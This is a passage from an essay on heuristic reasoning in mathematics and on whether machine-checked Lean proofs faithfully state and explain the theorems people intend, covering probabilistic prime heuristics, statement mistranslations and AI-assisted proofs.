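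We can then improve the estimate by adding relations that we do know about. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, so it is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 works the other way. The chance that two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only when x leaves remainder 2, which happens 1/3 of the time. We should therefore multiply the estimate by 3/4. Similar corrections apply to 5, 7 and so on. Here are the results for pairs below one million:

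| Assumptions | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|
| Every number has the same chance of being prime, 1/ln(1,000,000) | 5,239 |
| Each number x has its own chance, 1/ln x | about 6,250 |
| Also correct for divisibility by 2 | about 12,500 |
| Also correct for divisibility by 3 | about 9,370 |
| Correct for every prime | about 8,250 |
| Actual number of pairs | 8,169 |

The final estimate is about 1% too high. It grows without limit as we include larger numbers, so the argument gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. The conjecture could still be false, because this probability accounts for chance in how the primes fall but not for a relation that nobody has noticed. For example, applying the presumption to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

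### When the guess fails

Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, provides a stricter test because we know the answer. For n = 4 and a given value of a, there are a⁴ whole numbers from just above a⁴ up to 2a⁴. Exactly a of them have the form a⁴ + b⁴ with b no larger than a, and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If these two properties are unrelated, the expected number with both is a × 0.19a ÷ a⁴, or 0.19/a². This shrinks fast enough that the total over all values of a is small. After rounding the number of fourth powers down to a whole number, Christiano and colleagues get a 2.8% chance that any solution exists for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all larger exponents together.

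Further facts raise or lower the 2.8% estimate. The smallest a that contributes is 6, and the only fourth power in its range is 7⁴ = 2401. But 2401 − 6⁴ = 1105 isn't a fourth power, so the estimate drops to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so the cases aren't independent, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Accounting for how fourth powers are spread out raises it to 1.7%, and accounting for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. Ruling out many more small cases makes a solution very unlikely.

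For n = 3 the argument gives the wrong answer. The expected number of coincidences for each a is about 0.26/a, and the sum of these over all a grows without limit, so a solution seems certain. The estimate predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The actual reason is a formula that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Finding the formula was much easier than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but it still required mathematical insight.

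Heuristic arguments can also be right when a great mathematician is wrong. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fourth power. The same kind of estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

### A program that weighs arguments

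Formal logic has a definition of a valid proof, but there is no such definition for a good heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues proposed looking for one. Where a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, their *heuristic estimator* would take a quantity and any number of arguments, and return a best guess. It has to take several arguments at once because a heuristic argument never settles the matter, and another one may point the other way. They want the estimator to meet conditions such as these:

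- The estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If there is a proof that a quantity isn't negative, a corresponding argument keeps its estimate from being negative.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing, and neither does adding irrelevant ones.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate for their product is the product of their estimates.

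In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their conditions. The last condition is hard to satisfy even in simple cases. When three coins are tossed, the chance that the first two both land heads and the last two both land heads is 1/8. Multiplying the 1/4 chance for each pair gives 1/16, which is wrong because the pairs share the middle coin. A program could keep track of overlaps like this one, but in a large calculation it would have to combine many partial facts about which quantities are related. The best method they found for doing so often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

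Correct arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown quantities are each +1 or −1, so our best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the sum is −1, so the guess has moved further from the truth. Someone who chooses which proofs to show can therefore usually mislead an estimator. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because further arguments can't undo a valid proof.

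If an estimator did exist, it could cover a lot of mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for over 75% of these problems. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because there is no formal standard for "convincing", and without one it is easy to argue for whatever one already believes. Existing random models of the primes have the same problem, because people decide informally when a model applies and how to correct it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) takes the project further under the name "deductive estimation" and notes that few others have tried to formalise the rules of such arguments, although mathematicians use them in many fields.

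### Hunches about reasons

Gowers asks what "probably true" can mean when a statement is already either true or false. He answers that mathematicians are judging whether there is likely to be a reason for the statement to be true. He connects this judgement to truth through a "no-miracle" principle, which says that a surprising mathematical statement isn't true unless it is true for a reason.

Gowers's example is the belief that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. When he wrote, nobody had even ruled out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. He argues that any bias would have a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias visible within the first million digits. People had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding one. He admits that patterns can mislead. The number e^(π√163) looks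 like a whole number because twelve 9s follow its decimal point, but it isn't one. That pattern stops after a while, whereas a bias in π would have to begin only after trillions of digits.

The principle applies only to natural statements, because we can always invent an artificial one that fits the evidence. The Ramsey number R(k, k) is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either k who all know each other or k who are all strangers to each other. Combinatorialists are confident that it grows roughly like Cᵏ for some constant C. Gowers wrote down a formula that instead swings between 1.9ᵏ and 2.1ᵏ as k grows. If R(k, k) matched 2ᵏ up to some enormous k, mathematicians would conclude that it always does, but they would not conclude this if it matched Gowers's formula instead. To formalise hunches of this kind, we would need an exact definition of "natural". Gowers suggests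 that natural statements tend not to need arbitrary constants.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how a heuristic argument strengthens evidence. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but this alone means little because almost all numbers are larger. The random model of the primes, with corrections like those used above for twin primes, also predicts *how many* ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. For example, even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. The tables match these predictions closely. Any entry could have contradicted the model, so in Pólya's terms the tables confirm a consequence that would have been very unlikely if the model were wrong.

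In 2025 Eric Neyman, who had worked with Christiano on heuristic estimators, turned Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Consider a circuit that reversibly scrambles strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ strings that end in n zeros, and a random circuit should send about 1 in 2ⁿ of them to a string that also ends in n zeros. If a circuit sends none of them to such a string, that would be an astonishing coincidence unless the circuit's structure explains it. Neyman conjectured that an efficient program can recognise every such circuit when given a fairly short piece of advice about it, while for 99% of random circuits no advice would make the program accept. This replaces "there is a reason" with something a machine can check, though only for circuits of this type.

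### How confidence in a proof builds up

People who have a proof still believe the result only to some degree, because they might have missed a mistake. Small risks at each step add up, as described in the section on the formalisability thesis. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, propose that readers avoid this problem because proofs are networks rather than chains. A proof uses the same claim in several places, so an error on one path need not affect the others. Confidence also passes both ways between premises and conclusions. People trust 1 + 1 = 2 more than any axioms used to derive it, so they come to trust the axioms because 1 + 1 = 2 follows from them. Similarly, a hunch that a theorem is true adds to confidence in the steps of its proof.

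Viteri and DeDeo extracted the networks of claims in 48 Coq proofs, and added Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They then simulated a reader who starts out slightly inclined to believe each claim and repeatedly revises that belief based on the claims connected to it. As the error rate for each step falls, the reader's confidence jumps from uncertainty to near certainty instead of rising gradually. With a 1% error rate, the reader ended up more than 99% sure of the theorem in most of the Coq proofs. For Wiles's proof, the reader was 94% sure, partly because Wiles doesn't mention common lemmas every time he uses them, which leaves fewer connections in the network.

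If the reader relies too heavily on the theorem to judge the steps of its proof, confidence can fall, because doubts about the theorem spread to the steps and good axioms can't counteract them.

This models how belief could arise and doesn't measure what mathematicians believe. Viteri and DeDeo point out that a theorem with a flawed proof can also have many plausible consequences, and so come to be believed in the same way. They would need a collection of invalid proofs to find out whether the networks of such proofs look different. Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, model the community of mathematicians as a machine that makes random errors, and offer a Bayesian justification for trusting a claim more when several lines of reasoning support it.

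A formal proof removes most of the doubt about individual steps. But DeDeo and Duede note that people can only have inductive evidence that a formal proof corresponds to a particular informal one, so there is still a degree of belief to assess.

### Hunches that met an answer in 2026

Several old hunches were settled in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed what most mathematicians had thought probable, though Gowers had reported divided opinions in 2023. Andrew Odlyzko, who had calculated more of the relevant values than almost anyone, wouldn't have been especially surprised by a large counterexample. Three other beliefs turned out to be wrong.

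One was Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. If we place n points in a row, one unit apart, we get n − 1 pairs at that distance, and a suitable square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős thought that no arrangement does much better than the grid, but the counterexample showed that some do. It is hard to tell how many geometers had shared his belief. He offered $500 for a solution, which shows interest in the question but not how sure people were of the answer. The best proved upper bound, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3), so it had not ruled out arrangements much better than the grid.

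The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. In July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Belief in it had been weaker than its fame suggests. Many people published faulty proofs, but Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the subject, had reported suspicions that it was false in many variables.

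The best-documented belief is that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires about n log n steps. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured this in 1971, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes that many. Also in 2019, other researchers derived the same lower limit for circuits from an unproved conjecture about sending data through networks, so anyone who believed that conjecture had a reason to believe the limit. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps. Harvey wrote in a note that month that experts had widely believed n log n was the best possible.

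Much of the evidence for these three beliefs was that capable people had looked for a counterexample or a faster method without finding one. How much that should count depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose we give a conjecture a 50% chance of being true, and a search for a counterexample fails. If the search had a 90% chance of finding any counterexample that existed, our belief should rise to 91%. If it had only a 5% chance, our belief should rise to just 51%. Tao wrote that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. So the decades without a counterexample were weaker evidence than they seemed. The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is different because it includes detailed numerical predictions that came true.

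These three failures attracted attention because they were surprising, so they don't tell us how reliable expert hunches are in general. To measure that, we would need a list of hunches that people wrote down before anyone knew the answers, ideally with probabilities. William Gasarch's polls on P versus NP are a partial example. In the 2019 poll, 88% of respondents thought that P and NP are different, but this kind of poll doesn't measure how strongly each person holds that belief.

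## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

An AI system can settle a hunch in Lean only if someone first writes the hunch as a formal statement. Lean's kernel can't check whether that statement matches the informal one. This is probably the weakest point of machine-checked mathematics, and even a statement a line or two long can fail to match.

### Statements that look right

Many errors come from conventions that make sense inside Lean but surprise mathematicians. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 5 − 7 equals 0. The theorem below looks like Goldbach's conjecture, because it seems to ask for two primes whose sum is n:

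```lean
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The proof uses the primes 3 and 3 for every n. When n is 20, Lean evaluates 3 + 3 − 20 as 0, so the equation holds. Karazoupis submitted a deliberately misleading statement that relies on the same trick, and it passed all six kernel checks. Among 999,998 even numbers from 6 upwards, 3 + 3 was correct only for 6.

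Division has a similar trap:

```lean
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In ordinary mathematics, no number has 0 as its reciprocal, but in Lean, 0 does. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so its library defines any number divided by 0 as 0. This does little harm in proofs, since a theorem such as x/x = 1 lists x ≠ 0 as a hypothesis. But a new statement may not mean what its writer intended if they forgot that x could be 0.

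People also leave out conditions that every mathematician would take for granted. If we state Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers and forget to require that a, b and c are positive, it becomes false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Alexeev and Mixon (2025) came across a slip of this kind when they disproved a conjecture of Erdős in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets*. The conjecture involves remainders on division by a number v, and an existing Lean version accidentally allowed v to be 0. ChatGPT wrote their Lean proof, which runs to thousands of convoluted lines, but they checked the statement themselves.

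The faulty version came from a collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind started. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the collection has 7,559 statements, and its contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations. In 140 of these, the formaliser misrepresented the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. Another 103 came from Lean's conventions, and 9 from misplaced brackets or similar slips. In the other 39, the source itself omitted something or contained an error.

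One of the faulty definitions was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, with 0 for powers that don't appear, so the coefficient of x² in x + 1 is 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any claim beginning "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true, whatever came next. DeDeo and Duede recall a similar accident in another proof assistant, Isabelle, where someone formalised quadratic reciprocity, a famous theorem about primes, with a definition under which there were no primes.

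### The easy version of Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 without human help. The problem starts from a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, and lists all their powers. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different entries on the list. Erdős required that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

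The answer depends on whether the list includes 1, the zeroth power of every number. If it does, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. For each starting number d, the powers below a given entry N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), so the powers of all the starting numbers together add up to at least N − 1. Each entry is therefore at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, and a known result called Brown's criterion then implies that we can reach every whole number.

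If we remove the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and we can no longer make 5. We would have to show that only finitely many numbers can't be made, which is much harder. We also need a new condition, because if all the starting numbers were even, we could never make an odd number.

Erdős asked the harder question with three colleagues in a 1996 paper and the easier one in two later papers. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, then explained that Aristotle had correctly solved the easier version and that its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question in the later papers.

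The Lean statement contained a translation error, an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, as calling the statement a faithful formalisation of a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on Bloom's site. He seems to have been right. The translation matched Erdős's later wording, but that wording probably didn't express the question Erdős cared about.

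A mistranslation more directly affected an AI system's work on problem 918, about colouring infinite networks. A draft of the formal statement required certain parts of a network to need exactly a given infinite number of colours. Erdős had written "at most" in 1968 but left those words out a year later. DeepMind's AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped to expose the faulty wording.

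Sometimes a single word has several reasonable translations. Problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, meaning the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. This share doesn't always settle. For example, the share of numbers up to n that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 11% and 56% as n grows. A formaliser can require the share to settle, or can use its highest or lowest long-run value. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that a DeepMind system disproved one part of the problem when the share must settle and proved it for the highest value, while the version with the lowest value is still open.

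### Representation and tracking

DeDeo and Duede call the task of matching an informal proof with a formal one the correspondence problem. The formal proof must prove the same theorem, which they call *adequate representation*, and preserve how the informal steps depend on each other, which they call *tracking*. They argue that philosophers on both sides of the dispute about the formalisability thesis took for granted that we know what it means for a formal proof to correspond to an informal one.

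Tracking matters even for a theorem that nobody doubts. If mathematicians trust a clumsy proof and want to know whether an elegant one also works, they can't find out from a formal proof that doesn't track the elegant one.

We can establish both conditions only by collecting evidence. For representation, formalisers "stress-test" a definition by checking that it gives the expected results in many cases. Sidharth Hariharan, a leader of the project to formalise Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem, told DeDeo and Duede that some errors stay hidden "till you try something very bizarre or very deep".

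DeDeo and Duede think representation is usually easier to judge than tracking. Each result in a Lean file opens with its statement, which a trained reader can put into words, while the tactics that follow may work in ways people can't understand. Since formal projects contain many more explicit claims than the papers behind them, readers also have many intermediate statements to compare with the original. This advantage depends on people having divided up the proof to follow the original argument, which an AI system doesn't need to do.

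OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how a proof can meet one of the conditions without meeting another. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem lists four statements, A to D, and asks for a proof of any one of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI proved C and D, which state that a smooth flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Apart from changes to things like notation, the Lean code takes its statement from Formal Conjectures, so people unconnected with the proof had already written and reviewed what it had to prove. However, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to OpenAI's written proof. If they are right, the theorem stands, but the written proof still needs a separate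 check.

The Lean code released with a paper may also leave out the paper's main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), in a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. The Lean code therefore doesn't confirm the conjecture, and OpenAI had not said that it did.

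### Translation by machine

The word "autoformalisation" covers two tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. In one, people supply a formal statement and an AI system has to find a proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the system has to translate the definitions and statements into Lean. Lean can check whether the system has succeeded at the first task, but not at the second.

Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, saw this difficulty early. Szegedy wanted a system that would learn to reason by reading the whole of mathematics, and considered a simple design with a translator and a prover. The translator would propose several formal versions of a sentence, the prover would try to prove or refute each one, and the system would train on a version that was true but not trivial. If this filter were too weak, the system would train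 on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse. Szegedy also warned that a text may rely on assumptions stated many pages earlier or in a different book, and that authors sometimes use a word in subtly different senses within one paper.

*SemantEq* (2026) recounts that researchers tried to translate statements with machine translation methods in 2018. By 2022 large language models could do it after seeing a few examples. Later groups trained models specifically for the task. The table gives the best results from two recent tests.

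| Test | Material | Correct translations | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MathForm* (2026) | Easier algebra problems | 77% | Two human experts |
| *MathForm* | Harder algebra problems | 42% | Two human experts |
| Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas* | Definitions from graduate textbooks | 16.7% | An AI model |
| Patel and colleagues | Theorems, examples and exercises from the same books | 9.8% | An AI model |
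| Patel and colleagues | Entries that build on the longest chains of earlier concepts | 2.6% | An AI model |

The tests used different problems and judges, so the drop from 77% to 2.6% has several causes. In the textbook test, Lean rejected more than two thirds of the best model's definitions as badly formed, and the AI judge accepted 58.5% of the rest. The judge was unreliable. On a separate set of translations, it matched human labels for 80% of definitions and 75% of theorem statements. The models were also small or openly available, and weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so these figures show which material is hard rather than what AI can now do.

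Systems that are given the statement do far better. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes one that worked from target statements in a separate file and formalised all seven target theorems from two recent research papers, in about 27,000 lines of Lean.

Human reviewers also miss errors. People and AI systems together audited 100 statements in Formal Conjectures and found 14 that were unfaithful, though a human reviewer had approved each one. Seven changed the meaning only slightly and were at least as hard to prove as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The auditors treat 14% as a lower bound.

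### Catching a wrong statement

The most common safeguard is for an expert to read the Lean statement. Bloom personally reviewed the 18 machine-translated conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. The audit shows that this kind of review misses some errors. It also works only if the reader knows both the mathematics and Lean's conventions. A number theorist who didn't know about truncated subtraction would probably approve the false version of Goldbach's conjecture.

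Another method is to have a program translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. But a translator that overlooks the problem with the subtraction would turn `p + q - n = 0` into "p plus q minus n equals zero", which sounds correct, so the comparison can miss the error.

Test lemmas avoid this problem by relying on calculation. If a definition of "polynomial with odd coefficients" is right, we should be able to prove that x + 1 meets it, and trying to do so would have exposed the faulty definition at once. Over a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests or basic facts that help to check definitions. Such tests catch only definitions that give wrong answers in the cases somebody tried. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that checking a statement on particular numbers exposes false statements, but not true ones that differ from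 what the author meant. It proposes comparing the consequences of statements instead.

An AI prover can also help detect mistranslated statements. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and most of those it finds expose mistranslations. If a famous problem is solved in minutes, its formal statement is suspect. This method can't distinguish a faithful statement that nobody can prove from an unfaithful one that is just as hard. It also becomes less informative as provers improve, because a quick proof of a hard problem will no longer be surprising.

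If two people translate the same sentence separately, a prover can check whether each version implies the other. The check has to limit what the prover may use. Any two theorems imply each other, since each can be proved without the other, so an unrestricted check would count Fermat's Last Theorem as equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. The check also won't catch a mistake that both translators made, and shared mistakes are likely when they come from a convention built into the language.

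In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) judge a statement's faithfulness phrase by phrase rather than as a whole. They match each phrase with a piece of the formal version and record the assumptions behind the match, so a reader who disagrees can point to the phrase they dispute.

The Lean organisation's program Comparator stops a system from quietly changing a problem that people have already stated formally, or any definition behind it, by comparing both with a trusted copy. It doesn't help if the trusted copy is wrong. It works best when several people reviewed the copy before anyone had a proof, as with the Navier–Stokes problem, because nobody could then have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

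### Is a statement easier to check than a proof?

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that checking a translation is "dramatically cheaper than checking a proof". The example is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof fills hundreds of pages. The statement takes two lines:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
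```

Everything in the statement is familiar from school, and a careful reader can check the conditions one at a time. The same is true of many problems about whole numbers, and for these Miranda's claim is clearly right. The Riemann hypothesis is less simple. Lean's library can state it in a few lines, but they refer to the zeta function, whose definition rests on a good deal of other mathematics. Readers can rely on that definition because people have used it to prove many known facts about the function.

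The claim fails when a statement needs definitions that nobody has used before. In 2025 Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which says that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Lean's library had elliptic curves but neither of the quantities. Anyone stating the conjecture would have had to define both, and a reader would have had to check those definitions, and any others they relied on, without a history of successful use. The best test of a new definition is to prove known theorems with it, which can be a research project. Patel and colleagues found that an average entry in their textbooks depends on a chain of about 30 earlier concepts, each defined in terms of others. In advanced subjects, checking the statement can therefore mean checking a small library of definitions. This is probably still less work than checking the proof line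 by line, but not dramatically less.

It also matters whether anyone checks that the formal statement matches the informal one. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. For most readers, that authority includes whoever compared the two statements, and with hundreds of AI-written papers appearing at once, nobody may have compared them.

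None of the remedies removes human judgement. Each mechanical check compares one formal object with another, so someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. An AI model can also make that judgement, and on Patel and colleagues' labelled examples the best AI judge agreed with people on 86% of definitions and 80% of theorem statements. If such models come to read mathematics better than people do, their verdicts will deserve more trust than ours, but they will still be judgements, not proofs. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because the general problem is harder than deciding which Turing machines halt. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't imply that an ordinary theorem is hard to translate.

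With these remedies, someone who trusts the kernel, Comparator and a well-tested library needs to check only a few lines and the new definitions behind them. That can still be difficult, because the source may not settle what was meant. Rao (2025), in *Erdős Problem 288*, asked other formalisers whether Erdős's remark that a claim is perhaps true for "any k intervals" meant every k or some k.

Erdős problem 978 asked whether, for a certain kind of polynomial f of degree k, f(n) is infinitely often free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime's (k − 2)th power divides it. When k is 3, no prime could divide f(n), so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1, which can happen only finitely many times. Attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a new wording that excludes such values of k and adds a condition on primes. The formalisers had to work out which conditions the question needed before they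 could translate it.

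## Whether a machine-checked proof carries understanding

When the formal statement is right and Lean's kernel accepts the proof, we have excellent reason to believe the theorem, but we may still have no idea why it is true. Someone who understands a proof can usually explain why the author chose its steps, predict which changes to the statement would break the argument, and try the same idea on another problem. Mathematicians have argued for more than a century over whether readers can gain these abilities from a formal text, and over how much it matters if they can't.

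### Poincaré's chess spectator

Poincaré's objection that Hilbert had ignored the origin of his axioms is easiest to see in Hilbert's own example of replacing geometric terms with words like "table" and "chair". The theorems still hold after the change, but, as Venkatesh points out, nobody would ever come to understand geometry by reading about tables and chairs.

Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, thought that readers could check every small operation in a proof, and even learn the operations by heart in order, and still miss what holds them together. He compared them to a spectator at a chess game who knows only how the pieces move. The spectator can confirm that every move is legal, but to understand the game they would have to know why the player chose one legal move over another.

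Poincaré's mathematical example is the continuous function, which began as an image of an unbroken chalk line. Mathematicians later replaced the image with inequalities. A function f is continuous at a if, however small a distance we choose, f(x) stays within that distance of f(a) for every x close enough to a. He thought people who had completely forgotten the chalk line couldn't guess why anyone had built up these inequalities.

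Poincaré didn't want to go back to relying on drawn curves, because they had misled people. A drawn line has width, so it always seems to have a tangent, but some continuous functions have no derivative. He concluded that only logic gives certainty, and that people need intuition to invent proofs and to understand why the inventor chose a particular route. In a passage from 1908 that Today in Science History reprints, he joked about a machine that takes in assumptions and turns out theorems, like the legendary Chicago machine that turned live pigs into sausages.

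### Why people want proofs

Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, argued that mathematical knowledge is found mainly in proofs, and that theorems summarise only a small part of it. As Weatherall and Wolfson recount, he imagined an oracle that could tell us whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, even though it would seem to give a formalist everything they could want. His reason was that people invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

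The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports him. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof that assumed unique factorisation in number systems where it sometimes fails. Ernst Kummer had already found a way to repair this with what he called ideal numbers, and his idea grew into a large part of modern algebra. An oracle that only answered "true" would have given nobody a reason to work on any of this.

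Rav's other objection is that formal proofs cut the link between symbols and what the symbols are about. This is true of the kernel, but someone reading a Lean file still sees the names and definitions, and can think about groups or odd numbers while following it. Rav also assumed that automated provers can't produce new ideas, which is hard to maintain after the AI results of 2026. His oracle is less far-fetched than it was in 1999, since people can now get a correct answer to a famous question without learning a method from it.

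The best-known statement of this view is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his geometrization theorem as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work, whose proof he never published in full.

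Thurston wanted to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics rather than how they prove theorems. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People knew that the theorem was true and still wanted to understand it.

Thurston's main example is the derivative, which he could think of in at least seven ways. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6. This is the slope of the tangent, the speed at time 3 of something that has travelled t² metres after t seconds, and the multiplier in the best straight-line approximation near that point (3.01² is 9.0601, and 9 + 6 × 0.01 is 9.06). The differences between these ways of thinking begin to disappear when someone writes out a formal definition, but they still affect what a person can do next. A function that maps the plane to itself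 has no simple slope, but the idea of a best linear approximation still works.

Thurston also described how much mathematicians communicate outside their papers. Two specialists can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, with gestures and drawings, while the written version takes 15 or 20 pages and hours or days to read. He read papers in his own field for the thoughts "between the lines", and often found it easier to write out the formal part himself than to follow the author's version.

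Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, divides mathematics into an official part, in which people derive theorems from axioms, and a secret part, which consists of the mental techniques they use to do so. His evidence is his own career. He says one of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions, and that the hard part was sensing that something like it should exist. One of those definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, which earned him far more recognition. He worries that a public that sees only the official part will conclude that AI has made mathematicians unnecessary.

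Bessis's account concerns meaning and direction, which a theorem-proving system can succeed without conveying. But the account is one person's memory of a few results. Other statements, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are hard to prove even after everyone has agreed on the definitions.

### A group in one line

Venkatesh gives an example of a correct text that helps nobody to think. Groups usually have several axioms, but the program OTTER, which researchers developed at Argonne National Laboratory, helped William McCune to prove that one is enough. Suppose we can combine any two elements x and y into x · y, and that each x has a partner x⁻¹. The system is a group, with x⁻¹ as the inverse of x, exactly when this equation always holds:

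x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

It is easy to check that every group satisfies it. In a group, z · z⁻¹ does nothing and (u · y)⁻¹ is y⁻¹ · u⁻¹, so the part in the outer brackets reduces to u⁻¹ · x. Its inverse is x⁻¹ · u, and multiplying by x leaves u. The difficult part is to derive the group laws from this equation alone. OTTER's proof takes about thirty lines, and the second is:

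x · ((((y · y⁻¹) · (z · u)⁻¹) · (v · v⁻¹)) · (z · x))⁻¹ = u

Venkatesh challenges readers to work out how to get from the first line to the second. The step uses two copies of the axiom. Let Y be ((y · y⁻¹) · (z · u)⁻¹) · (v · v⁻¹). With suitable substitutions, one copy becomes (v · v⁻¹) · (u · Y)⁻¹ = z, and the other becomes x · (Y · (((v · v⁻¹) · (u · Y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u. The left-hand side of the first equation appears inside the second, and replacing it with z gives OTTER's line.

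After working through this, we are like Poincaré's chess spectator: we know that the step is valid, but not why anyone would choose Y. Splitting the proof into smaller steps makes each one easier to check but makes the proof longer. In 1965 John Alan Robinson, whose work shaped the Argonne programs, argued that the steps in a proof had traditionally been small enough for a person to grasp in a single act of thought, and that a computer didn't need this limit.

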